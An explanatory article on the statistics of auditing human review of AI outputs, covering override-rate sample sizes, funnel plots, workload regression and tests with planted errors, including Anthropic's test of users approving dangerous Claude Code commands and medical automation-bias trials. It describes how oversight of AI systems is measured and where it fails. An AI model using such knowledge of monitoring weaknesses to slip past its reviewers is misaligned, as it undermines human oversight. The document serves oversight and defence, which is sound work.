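For the two shifts, *p*₁ is 0.04, *p*₂ is 0.01 and *p̄* is 0.025. The two terms in the brackets are 0.433 and 0.185. The square of their sum is 0.3816, and dividing by 0.03² gives 424 decisions per shift. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) has a simpler version of the formula, which gives 422.

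If the AI system is wrong only 1% of the time, the same fall in detection lowers the override rate from 0.8% to 0.2%, and the requirement rises to 2,169 decisions per shift. At 50 decisions a day on each shift, collecting the sample would take nine working days in the first case and almost nine working weeks in the second. Both samples contain about the same number of AI errors, 21 or 22 per shift, because detection can be measured only on errors.

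Smaller failures take much more data to find. In this table, the day shift always catches 80% of errors.

| Detection rate at night | Decisions per shift, *e* = 5% | Decisions per shift, *e* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 424 | 2,169 |
| 40% | 1,141 | 5,851 |
| 60% | 5,301 | 27,278 |

A night shift that catches 60% of errors instead of 80% lets through twice as many. With a good AI system, an organisation would need more than 27,000 decisions on each shift to detect that difference from override rates.

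Real shifts are seldom the same size. If the night shift handles one decision in five, the test needs about 295 decisions at night and 1,180 by day, or 1,475 in all instead of the 848 needed with equal shifts. The log in the opening example easily exceeds this total. Its gap between shifts is 6.6 standard errors, but nobody had found it because nobody had split the log by shift.

False overrides also increase the number of decisions needed. If reviewers on both shifts wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs, the override rates become 5.9% and 2.9%. The gap is still three points, but the extra overrides add noise, so the test requires 733 decisions per shift. If tired reviewers reject more correct outputs as they miss more errors, the two changes can cancel out, and override rates would not reveal the difference at any sample size.

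The usual 5% significance level and 80% power are conventions that Naqvi and colleagues trace to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect and offered this as a default for behavioural research. In human oversight, a missed failure may be the more serious error, because it lets wrong decisions through every night, whereas a false alarm means someone spends an afternoon rereading files. Raising the power to 90% increases the number of decisions needed from 424 to 568. A one-sided test, which looks only for a lower override rate at night, would need 334 at 80% power, but Naqvi and colleagues want an explicit justification for that choice, and an unusually high rate at night would be worth investigating too.

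The formula also relies on an approximation that is unreliable when counts are small, and 424 night decisions would contain only about four overrides. A continuity correction allows for this and raises the number of night decisions needed from 424 to 489. *Effect of housing construction material on childhood acute respiratory infection*, a study of hospital patients in Bangladesh, used the same correction, which raised its required number of cases from 205 to 223.

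### Twenty reviewers with fifty decisions each

Managers often want to compare individual reviewers. Suppose 20 attentive reviewers have each handled 50 decisions, with an expected override rate of 0.8%. Each has a 67% chance of recording no overrides, so about 13 of the 20 will record none. About five will record one, and one will probably record two or more.

All 20 reviewers review in exactly the same way, but a dashboard would show 13 who never override, five who override 2% of the time and one at 4% or higher. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing. A manager who applied that rule here would wrongly accuse most of the team of rubber-stamping.

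Suppose that one of the 20 really does approve everything. That reviewer will have an empty log, but so will about 13 of the 19 attentive colleagues. If the manager picks someone with an empty log to investigate, the chance of picking the right person is about 7%, compared with 5% when choosing from the whole team at random.

England's health service had this problem when it began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in 2013. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how likely the figures were to reveal a surgeon whose patients died unusually often. For colon cancer surgery, 3% of patients died within 90 days, and the median surgeon had 55 operations in the three years of data. With 55 operations, a surgeon whose true death rate was three times the national figure had only about a 20% chance of being detected. Raising that chance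 to 90% would take more than 200 operations.

The published figures for six types of operation placed all but one surgeon in the acceptable range. Harrison and colleagues were not surprised, and they warn that a result within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

An auditor of override rates is worse off, because the suspicious rates are the low ones and a count cannot go below zero. If attentive reviewers override 4% of outputs, 11% of them will have no overrides in 55 decisions. Even zero overrides is then too common to count as unusually low at the 5% level, so the test has no power. It first gains some at 74 decisions, when an attentive reviewer's chance of having no overrides falls below 5%.

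Harrison and colleagues suggest analysing rare events mainly at hospital level and judging individual surgeons on more common events. By the same logic, an organisation with few overrides should compare override rates between teams or shifts, and compare individual reviewers only after they have handled many more cases.

### Sixty comparisons at once

Dividing 20 reviewers' records among three shifts produces 60 segments. If the auditor tests each segment at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, about three will look abnormal by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. Very small segments produce fewer false alarms, but only because they have too few decisions for the test to flag anything, including a real problem.

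The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 60 tests, each result must reach the 0.083% level, and the chance of any false alarm across all of them stays below 5%. The stricter threshold reduces power, so a comparison that needed 424 decisions per group now needs about 950 to keep the same power. Holm's method applies the same threshold to the most extreme result and relaxes it step by step for the others. It gives the same protection against false alarms and always detects at least as many differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

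Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm, which makes sense if an alarm leads to disciplinary action. If an alarm only leads a colleague to reread some files, an organisation can tolerate a few false ones. It could instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Allowing a rate of 10%, for example, would let it find more of the real failures.

### When decisions come from the same people

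All these sample sizes assume that decisions are independent, but one reviewer's decisions resemble one another because a cautious person is cautious in all of them. The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, corrects for this as it did for clumps of AI errors. Here *m* is the number of decisions per reviewer, and *ρ* measures how alike one reviewer's decisions are.

With 50 decisions per reviewer and *ρ* = 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so the 1,000 decisions by 20 reviewers carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Adding more decisions from the same reviewers helps less and less. If each of the 20 handled 500 cases, their 10,000 decisions would be equivalent to only about 385 independent ones, and more cases per reviewer could never raise that number above 400 (20 / 0.05). If 200 reviewers made 50 decisions each, the 10,000 decisions would be equivalent to about 2,900.

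This can make a comparison between shifts infeasible. If different people work days and nights, the number of decisions needed per shift rises from 424 to about 1,460. Each reviewer can contribute the equivalent of at most 20 independent decisions, so the organisation needs at least 22 reviewers on each shift, however long it collects data, and many night teams are smaller than that.

Sometimes only one side of the comparison is clustered. Day decisions might come from a large pool of staff who each review one or two cases, while a handful of people make all the night decisions. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* covers the equivalent problem in medicine, where only one of two groups of patients has group therapy. It applies the design effect only to the clustered group. With 50 decisions per night reviewer and *ρ* = 0.05, the comparison then needs about 630 decisions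 per shift.

The result depends heavily on *ρ*, so borrowing a value from another setting is risky. Naqvi and colleagues report 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for teaching delivered at clinical sites or in training programmes. For override rates around 4%, a *ρ* of 0.05 would mean a very uneven team. Reviewers' true rates would vary with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, so some would hardly ever override and others would reject one output in ten. A *ρ* of 0.01 implies a standard deviation of 2 points, and the requirement falls to about 630 decisions and at least five reviewers per shift. An organisation can estimate its own value from a few months of records.

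The correction also depends on what the auditor wants to know. To conclude that night work in general weakens review, the auditor must allow for the chance that this night team happens to include careless people. The auditor can leave differences between reviewers out of the error margin if the question is only whether these particular people overrode less than those on the day shift. It is better still if the same people rotate between shifts, because the auditor can then compare each person's night decisions with their own day decisions, which largely cancels out personal habits.

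### Partial pooling and funnel plots

Partial pooling estimates a reviewer's override rate by combining the reviewer's record with the team's, giving the team's record more weight when the reviewer has made fewer decisions. For a reviewer with no overrides in 50 decisions, this is a more sensible estimate than the observed rate of 0%.

A simple version starts each reviewer with some imaginary decisions, overridden at the team's rate, and adds the reviewer's real decisions to them. The number of imaginary decisions is 1/*ρ* − 1, so it is larger when reviewers' override rates are more alike. With a team rate of 4% and *ρ* = 0.01, each reviewer starts with 99 imaginary decisions, including 3.96 overrides.

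| Reviewer's record | Observed rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 overrides in 50 | 0% | 2.7% |
| 5 overrides in 50 | 10% | 6.0% |
| 0 overrides in 500 | 0% | 0.7% |

The first and third reviewers both have an observed rate of zero, but only the third now looks unusual. This largely prevents part-timers and new starters from being wrongly suspected.

Partial pooling can also hide reviewers who rubber-stamp. A new reviewer who approves everything will have an estimated override rate of 2.7% after 50 decisions, which looks unremarkable. The method also assumes that reviewers with few cases resemble the rest of the team. In the American surgical data, the low-volume hospitals with no deaths from pancreatic surgery later did worse than the others, so the assumption can fail for low-volume groups, whose estimates depend on it most. If the whole team is rubber-stamping, pooling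 moves everyone's estimate towards an average that is already too low.

A funnel plot deals with the same problem visually. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, describes the statistician David Spiegelhalter's work on these plots, which he set out in 2005. For override rates, each dot is a reviewer, plotted by number of decisions along the bottom and override rate up the side. A horizontal line marks the team's rate. Curved limits on either side show how far chance alone could move a reviewer from that rate, and they narrow as decisions increase, giving the plot its funnel shape. At a team rate of 4%, the 95% limits run from about 0.2% to 7.8% for 100 decisions, and from 3.1% to 4.9% for 2,000.

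The funnel plot replaces the league table. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, the documentation for a statistics package, calls league tables a bad idea for comparing hospitals. A league table always puts someone at the bottom, even when everyone is within the funnel plot's limits. Many funnel plots add a second pair of limits at 99.8%, which makes false alarms unlikely even with dozens of reviewers. With a team override rate of 4%, though, a reviewer who never overrides needs 170 decisions to fall below the lower 99.8% limit. With a team rate of 0.8%, it takes about 860.

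With very large numbers of decisions, the limits become so narrow that harmless differences, such as one reviewer getting slightly harder cases, push people outside them. Spiegelhalter widened the limits to allow for differences that the data cannot explain, so that they eventually run parallel instead of closing in. In hospital comparisons, this allows for imperfect adjustment for patients' health. But the unexplained differences between reviewers may come from some people reading carefully and others skimming, in which case wider limits would treat the skimming as normal variation.

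### Workload as a number

Shifts are a rough stand-in for the conditions that weaken review. A quiet night may be easier than a busy afternoon, so measuring workload directly, for example as decisions per hour, can make more sense. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, type of risk and period. When the load exceeds this limit, the organisation would slow the queue, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. To set the limit sensibly, the organisation needs to know how review changes as load rises.

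A common approach divides hours into "busy" and "quiet" and compares the two. This treats an hour just above the dividing line like the busiest hour of the year. Logistic regression avoids the problem by keeping workload as a number:

ln(*o* / (1 − *o*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × workload

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of an override, and *β*₁ is the change in that logarithm with each extra unit of workload. A negative *β*₁ means that reviewers override less when they are busier, which suggests a load-dependent failure if busy hours bring the same mix of cases as quiet ones.

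Suppose the override rate is 3% at average workload and the odds of an override fall by a third with each standard deviation of extra work. The rate would then be about 6.5% in very quiet hours and 1.4% in very busy ones. When workload follows a bell curve, the approximate number of decisions needed is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (*o*(1 − *o*)*β*₁²)

where *o* is the rate at average workload and *β*₁ is measured per standard deviation, here ln(2/3), or −0.405. The answer is about 1,640 decisions in total. Splitting the same hours into busy and quiet halves would require about half as many decisions again.

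The regression assumes a steady decline. If reviewers cope well up to 40 cases an hour and then start approving cases without checking them, a straight line will spread the sudden drop over the whole range and may give a load limit that is far too high or too low. The organisation can fit a curve instead, but a curve has more quantities to estimate, so it needs more overrides.

A regression can include shift and reviewer along with workload, but by an old rule of thumb it needs ten events for each quantity it estimates, apart from the baseline. Events are cases of the rarer outcome, which in an approval queue is the override. A model with workload, three shifts and 20 reviewers estimates 22 quantities besides the baseline (one for workload, two for shifts and 19 for reviewers), so it needs 220 overrides. That means 5,500 decisions at an override rate of 4%, or 27,500 at 0.8%. The 1,000 decisions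 by the attentive team above would contain about eight overrides, too few for even one predictor.

Some statisticians have found that the rule can be too strict, because five to nine events per predictor can be enough. Others concluded that the ratio is an unreliable guide, because a model's accuracy also depends on the total sample size and on how common the event is. They prefer to choose an acceptable prediction error and calculate the sample size needed to achieve it.

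The rule also poses a problem for auditors because it concerns whether a model's estimates are stable, not whether a test has enough power. For workload alone, it requires ten overrides, or about 330 decisions at an override rate of 3%, which is a fifth of the 1,640 needed to detect the effect reliably. The rule is therefore useful mainly for stopping an analyst from putting 22 quantities into a model with eight overrides.

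If a regression gives each reviewer a separate coefficient, the best-fitting value for a reviewer with no overrides is minus infinity, and software may output a huge negative number with a meaningless error margin. A multilevel model avoids this problem by partially pooling the reviewers, and it also accounts for clustering.

### Whether load affects some reviewers more than others

A manager who knows that oversight weakens when workload is high will probably want to know which reviewers are affected. New reviewers might struggle in busy hours while experienced ones cope. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of workload depends on the type of reviewer.

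Estimating an interaction takes far more data than estimating the effect it modifies. Suppose half the decisions come from busy hours and half from quiet ones, and new and experienced reviewers each make half of both. The overall effect of load is the difference between busy and quiet hours, estimated from all the decisions. The interaction is the difference between the load effects for new and experienced reviewers, each estimated from only half the decisions, so its standard error is twice as large. Estimating it as precisely as the overall effect therefore takes four times the sample. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), Andrew Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the overall effect, which multiplies the required sample by four again, to 16 times the original.

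A study with 80% power to find the overall effect has only 10% power to find such an interaction. When it finds one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach statistical significance.

The figure of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. In examples from Gelman's follow-up under the same title (2023), an interaction as large as the overall effect needs four times the sample, and one twice as large needs no increase. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types, because the required sample size depends on whether the second group shows a weaker effect, no effect, or a reversed one.

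Low override rates rule out some of the larger interactions, which would be easier to detect. Suppose both groups override 4% of outputs in quiet hours, and load lowers the overall rate by three percentage points. The new reviewers' rate can fall by at most four points, to zero, so the experienced reviewers' rate must fall by at least two. The largest possible interaction is therefore two points, or two-thirds of the overall effect. Detecting an interaction of that size takes about 7,600 decisions, compared with 848 for the overall effect. If the rates instead fall by 3.75 points for new reviewers and 2.25 for experienced ones, which matches Gelman's assumption, detecting the interaction takes about 13,500 decisions.

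Analysts often overlook this requirement because they test the two groups separately. They find a significant fall among new reviewers and no significant fall among experienced ones, and conclude that load affects only the new reviewers. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake as one reason why so many small studies appear to find interactions. The experienced group's result may have just missed significance, and the two falls may be nearly the same size, so only a direct test of the difference between them can show whether load affects the groups differently.

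Whether load appears to affect reviewers differently also depends on the scale of measurement. If load cuts one reviewer's override rate from 8% to 2% and another's from 4% to 1%, the first falls by twice as many percentage points, but both fall by three-quarters. A comparison in points shows an interaction between reviewer and load, while a logistic regression shows almost none. If the reviewers differ only in how error-prone their cases are, the proportional comparison is fairer, because both have lost the same share of their ability to detect errors.

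### What to fix before looking at the data

An auditor who searches a log long enough will find a segment that looks bad. Data Colada describes researchers who get a disappointing result and then split their sample by the age of the participants' fathers until something becomes significant. An auditor with columns for reviewer, shift, weekday, office and case type can do much the same without meaning to. The auditor can guard against this by making four decisions and writing them down before opening the log.

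The auditor should name a few segments in advance. In the opening example, a single comparison of nights with days needs 424 decisions per shift, but with 60 segments each comparison needs more than twice as many. If an unplanned pattern turns up, the auditor can treat it as a suspicion and test it on the following month's records.

The people who bear the consequences should decide the smallest difference that matters. Hickey and colleagues say that a statistician cannot decide this for a surgeon, and Naqvi and colleagues advise against just taking the smallest difference that the data could detect. Lijo suggests working it out by dividing the time a faster way of working saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. In the opening example, the night shift lets through three more errors per 100 decisions than the day shift. If its reviewers save three minutes on each decision, the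 faster review saves time overall only if an error takes less than 100 minutes to correct.

The calculation can also start from the time lost to an error. If that is ten hours, the three minutes justify at most one extra error per 200 decisions. Errors increase by that much when detection falls from 80% to 70%, which lowers the override rate from 4% to 3.5%. Detecting that drop would take about 22,700 decisions per shift. An organisation that works this out in advance knows that its log contains too few decisions. If it runs the test anyway on a few hundred, it will probably find no significant difference and may take that as good news.

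A longer time window provides more decisions but can hide a short failure. If the night reviewers' override rate falls to 1% for one week in four and is otherwise 4%, their monthly rate is 3.25%. Distinguishing that from the day shift's 4% takes about 9,750 decisions per shift, compared with 424 if the auditor examines only the right week. The window should also not span a change to the AI system, and the plan should give the dates of any repeated looks at the data.

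The correction for multiple tests has to cover every comparison the auditor plans to make, including those that turn out to show nothing of interest. The choice of method should depend on the consequences of a flag, with Holm's method used if someone could lose their job and false discovery rate control used if the flag only prompts a second reading.

If the available decisions are too few, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the power they provide. With 200 decisions per shift, the chance of detecting the gap in the opening example is just under one half. The organisation can then wait for more data or combine records from several offices. Naqvi and colleagues point out that power calculated from the results adds nothing to the significance test, so the organisation has to calculate it beforehand.

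## Tests with planted errors

An organisation with too few decisions to compare its shifts can wait for more, or it can plant errors in the review queue and record which ones the reviewers override. Every planted case is an error, so *e* is 1 in the formula *o* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and the override rate *o* on planted errors equals the detection rate *d*.

Most ordinary decisions give the reviewer nothing to catch, while every planted error does, so a test needs far fewer cases.

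### How many planted errors a test needs

For the day shift that catches 80% of errors and the night shift that catches 20%, the formula for comparing two groups now has *p*₁ = 0.8, *p*₂ = 0.2 and *p̄* = 0.5. The two terms in the brackets are 1.386 and 0.476, and the square of their sum is 3.467. Dividing this by 0.6² gives 9.6, so the test needs 10 planted errors per shift. Comparing the same shifts by override rate took 424 ordinary decisions per shift at an AI error rate of 5%, and 2,169 at 1%.

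Those ordinary samples each contained about 21 real errors, twice as many as the planted test uses. An ordinary log requires extra cases because a night with few overrides may just have had few errors. The planted test avoids this problem because the tester knows exactly how many planted errors each shift received.

The normal curve behind the formula is a poor approximation for ten cases. Fisher's exact test, which adds up the exact probabilities of the possible results, has only 64% power with 10 planted errors per shift and 81% with 12. The continuity correction is quicker to calculate and slightly more conservative.

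| Detection rate at night (80% by day) | Planted errors per shift | With continuity correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 13 |
| 40% | 23 | 28 |
| 60% | 82 | 91 |

Ten planted errors are enough to reveal a large gap between shifts, but they give only a rough estimate of each shift's detection rate. If the night shift misses all ten, the upper bound on its detection rate is 26%, so its reviewers may still be catching one error in four. If the day shift catches eight, the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. It takes 29 misses in a row to show that a detection rate is below 10%.

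The saving is even greater for individual reviewers. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, it took 592 ordinary decisions to distinguish a skimmer, who catches 10% of errors, from an attentive reviewer, who catches 80%. Four planted errors can do the same, because a rule that flags anyone who catches fewer than two will flag 95% of skimmers and about 3% of attentive reviewers.

For a comparison between shifts, the tester should spread the planted errors over as many reviewers as possible. One reviewer's results on planted errors are probably more alike than their results in an ordinary log, where most of the variation comes from whether the AI was wrong. If *ρ* is 0.3, fifteen planted errors shared among five reviewers carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Giving one error to each of fifteen reviewers would provide the information of all fifteen.

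A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so a test also needs outputs known to be correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* pairs its flawed cases with matched cases that have no flaw. The share of these unflawed cases that a reviewer rejects estimates *f*.

Once a test has estimated *d* and *f*, the ordinary log becomes more useful too, because the formula for the override rate can be rearranged to give the AI error rate:

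*e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the hiring example, where *o* was 4.9%, *f* was 2% and *d* was 60%, this gives the correct answer of 5%. The organisation would learn how often its tool is wrong without rereading any applications. But if the 60% came from six catches in ten planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the tool's error rate between about 3% and 12%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch planted errors as often as real ones.

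### Dangerous commands in a coding agent

The largest recent test of this kind concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. In its manual setting, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's post of 7 August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports 97%, an override rate of 3%.

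Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many users are approving by reflex, although it says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users do reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, but a plan may give them more to disagree with than a permission prompt does. The rate covers only the prompts that people see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

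To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers rejected the command and 910 approved it, a detection rate of 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%).

Detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A test needs about 106 people in each group to detect this drop with 80% power. A study of this size could easily have had that many, but the post doesn't give the group sizes or a margin of error. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts than testers who read, so part of the drop may be due to a larger share of fast clickers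 among those who reached 50 prompts.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The bad commands were easy to spot, and people would probably catch fewer subtle ones.

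Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The post announces that an automated check will replace manual approval as the default for many customers, and poor human performance supports that decision. The design is clear enough to repeat, and an independent test on people's own projects would be more convincing.

### Doctors with an unreliable AI aid

Medical researchers have planted errors in larger numbers. In a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI aid. The researchers lowered the aid's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

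In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so physicians could be right only by disagreeing with it. They rejected at least about 58% of the wrong answers, far more than the coding testers did. Yet only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. A reviewer can apparently correct many individual errors without noticing that the system is producing more of them.

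The trial also tested a popular remedy, in which reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this a condition of effective oversight. It didn't help in the trial, and in the last block the physicians who used it scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so this result should be replicated before anyone abandons the technique. Neely adds that the task covered a single diagnostic skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the aid failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice.

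Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier experiment that is probably the best known in this area. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

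| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning that reports these figures, calls the comparison strong but warns against applying the numbers directly to practice. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, and a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be unusually bad.

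The doctors in those two experiments had to correct a wrong classification, but a planted error can also be a false alarm. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans in which the AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with its false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Thirty readings were enough to detect the large effect on inexperienced readers, but thirty readings from about three people could easily have missed a modest effect on very experienced ones.

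Experience seems to help people catch AI errors in some tasks but not in others. Digital Health Insights reported experiments in which doctors were apparently no better than lay people at spotting an AI system's errors in classifying patients, even after seeing evidence that contradicted the system. So an organisation shouldn't assume its senior reviewers can skip the test.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

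Airports routinely test security officers with planted errors. Officers rarely see a real bomb or gun on their X-ray screens, so the number of weapons they find reveals little about how many they would miss. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the usual solution, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it.

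Many countries require threat image projection, which inserts images of fake threats into the X-ray images that airport security officers screen. It is meant to improve officers' detection of real threats and to identify officers whose detection is too poor. Because it runs during normal work, it also records hits and misses that researchers can break down by time on duty.

Airport officers look for the weapon themselves, while a reviewer in an approval queue sees the AI system's recommendation first and has to resist it, so an airport detection rate doesn't show what rate an approval queue should achieve. The testing routine transfers better, because an organisation can mix known errors into real work, keep them harmless, and keep testing for years.

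Clinical laboratories in the United States have a similar duty. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that they must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

### When reviewers can tell a planted error from a real one

Reviewers who suspect that a case is a test will probably look harder at it. Pistillo and colleagues expect planted tests to overstate detection in real work for this reason. The size of the bias depends on how many planted errors give themselves away. If reviewers recognise a share *r* of them and always reject those, the measured detection rate is

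*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*

When reviewers recognise a quarter of the planted errors as tests, a night shift that normally catches 20% of errors will score 40%, and a day shift that normally catches 80% will score 85%. Recognition raises weak reviewers' scores the most, so the gap between the shifts narrows from 60 points to 45, and the number of planted errors needed per shift rises from 10 to 17.

Even airports, which have long used this method, have trouble making planted cases look natural. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that projected images sometimes contain visual artefacts or show implausible scenarios, which could make the method less effective. In an approval queue, a reviewer might recognise a planted error by a customer number outside the normal range, an odd timestamp or a name seen last month. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises organisations to treat their test cases as sensitive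 and rotate them. Organisations can also check whether planted errors look natural by mixing them with real past errors and asking a few colleagues to tell them apart.

Planted errors can also be too easy. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, with 100 errors planted in ten papers. The first errors were too basic to separate good systems from bad ones. To make harder ones, the testers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. For example, they removed the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. Human reviewers of AI outputs face a similar problem, since a missing fact in a summary is harder to notice than a wrong one.

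Some planted errors are not real errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserted errors into papers, and its researchers then checked 40 of the errors by hand. They judged 33 to be valid, two not to be true errors and five to be ambiguous. At the same rates, about two of 12 planted errors would be doubtful, and a flawless reviewer could score only ten. A second expert should therefore check every planted error before anyone uses it to judge a colleague.

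The AI system's own past mistakes are a good source of planted errors because they are realistic, but they are biased towards mistakes that somebody noticed. Adding invented errors of other types helps to cover the rest. The tester should report the results for each type separately, because reviewers may catch nearly every wrong amount on an invoice but hardly any invoices assigned to the wrong supplier.

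### How often to plant errors

Planted errors make errors more common in the queue, even if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. A reviewer may therefore catch a larger share of errors in a test with many planted errors than in ordinary work.

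The bias can lead an organisation to seriously underestimate how many errors get through. For example, a reviewer might catch 80% of errors during a test but only 60% in an ordinary week. If 100,000 decisions contain 1,000 errors, the organisation will believe that 200 get through when 400 do.

The results of the three larger tests above fit the prevalence effect, but the tasks and people differed too much for the pattern to count as evidence. The coding testers met one dangerous command in a session and caught 14%, the radiologists got between 20% and 46% of cases right when 12 suggestions in 40 were wrong, and the physicians got about 58% right when every suggestion was wrong. A cleaner design changes only how often the target appears. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared radiologists' readings of mammograms in routine screening, where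 cancer is rare, with readings of the same mammograms in a set where half the cases were cancers. An organisation could do the same with past cases from its own queue.

The obvious remedy, planting errors rarely, removes much of the method's advantage. The table assumes a tool that is wrong 1% of the time and a test that needs 12 planted errors per shift.

| Planting rate | Decisions per shift to collect 12 planted errors | Share of the queue that is wrong |
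|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 240 | 6.0% |
| 1 in 50 | 600 | 3.0% |
| 1 in 200 | 2,400 | 1.5% |

If one decision in 200 is a planted error, the shift has to handle 2,400 decisions, slightly more than the 2,169 needed to compare override rates. The planted test is still better evidence, because it measures detection regardless of the system's error rate on each shift. But an organisation may not be able to have both a realistic queue and a quick result.

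A large organisation can avoid this trade-off by testing many people once each. If each of 12 reviewers on a shift gets one planted error on the same day, the test finishes that day, and no reviewer sees enough extra errors to change their expectations. Anthropic's study used this design, with one dangerous command per tester. A team of three is too small for this and would have to collect its results over months.

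Another answer is to plant errors every week indefinitely. Reviewers who catch more errors because errors are more frequent will then catch more of the real ones too, so the higher score is accurate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planted faults partly to keep reviewers in the habit of checking, and airports project images of weapons onto baggage X-rays for the same purpose. The score is misleading if the organisation tests for a fortnight, stops, and keeps quoting the result. It is also misleading if reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases, because they can then catch those without getting better at finding real errors.

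### Keeping test cases harmless

The most serious practical objection to planting errors is that a missed one could do damage. If a reviewer approves a planted loan rejection and it goes out, a real applicant loses a loan. The organisation therefore has to stop the planted output after the reviewer's decision and before it takes effect. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that testers periodically inject proposed actions that are harmless but materially wrong, and intercept them after the reviewer has responded.

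Anthropic removed the risk more simply, by changing only the text the tester saw. The dangerous command appeared only on the screen, just as a projected weapon appears only in the X-ray image. If a planted error uses a real person's file, someone must still properly review the true recommendation afterwards, and the delay should be short. Invented files avoid that problem but are harder to make convincing.

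The software must also label planted cases so that analysts can exclude them from the ordinary override rate. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, planting one error in every 50 outputs raises an attentive reviewer's recorded override rate from 0.8% to about 2.4%. A manager who doesn't know about the test may conclude that the tool has got much worse.

Planting errors also means monitoring employees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) supports planted errors but warns that the data could end up in performance reviews, and that people may start to work towards the measure instead of its purpose. It suggests responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers who expect punishment for a miss have a strong reason to hunt for test cases and warn their colleagues about them. Telling staff in advance that planted errors exist,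 without saying when or where, is fairer than secrecy and matches what airports and laboratories already do.

### Proposals for AI oversight

Several recent proposals would make such tests a normal part of human oversight. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, the results would affect how a bank classifies its AI agent. A bank can claim that a person approves every material action only if those approvals are substantive. If the records show reflexive acceptance, the agent counts as one that handles whole tasks on its own and asks for help when uncertain, regardless of its settings. Hsu and colleagues suggest catch rates on injected errors as one indicator, but they don't specify an adequate rate or how many errors to inject.

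*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking the catch rate over time and measuring how many planted faults reviewers find without the AI system's help. Comparing the two results helps explain why a reviewer misses faults. A reviewer who finds 80% of faults alone but 20% with the AI system's recommendation on the screen has the necessary skill and is deferring to the system. One who finds 20% either way needs training or a different job, and a slower queue may not help. Neely proposes that executives set catch rates below which the AI system must defer.

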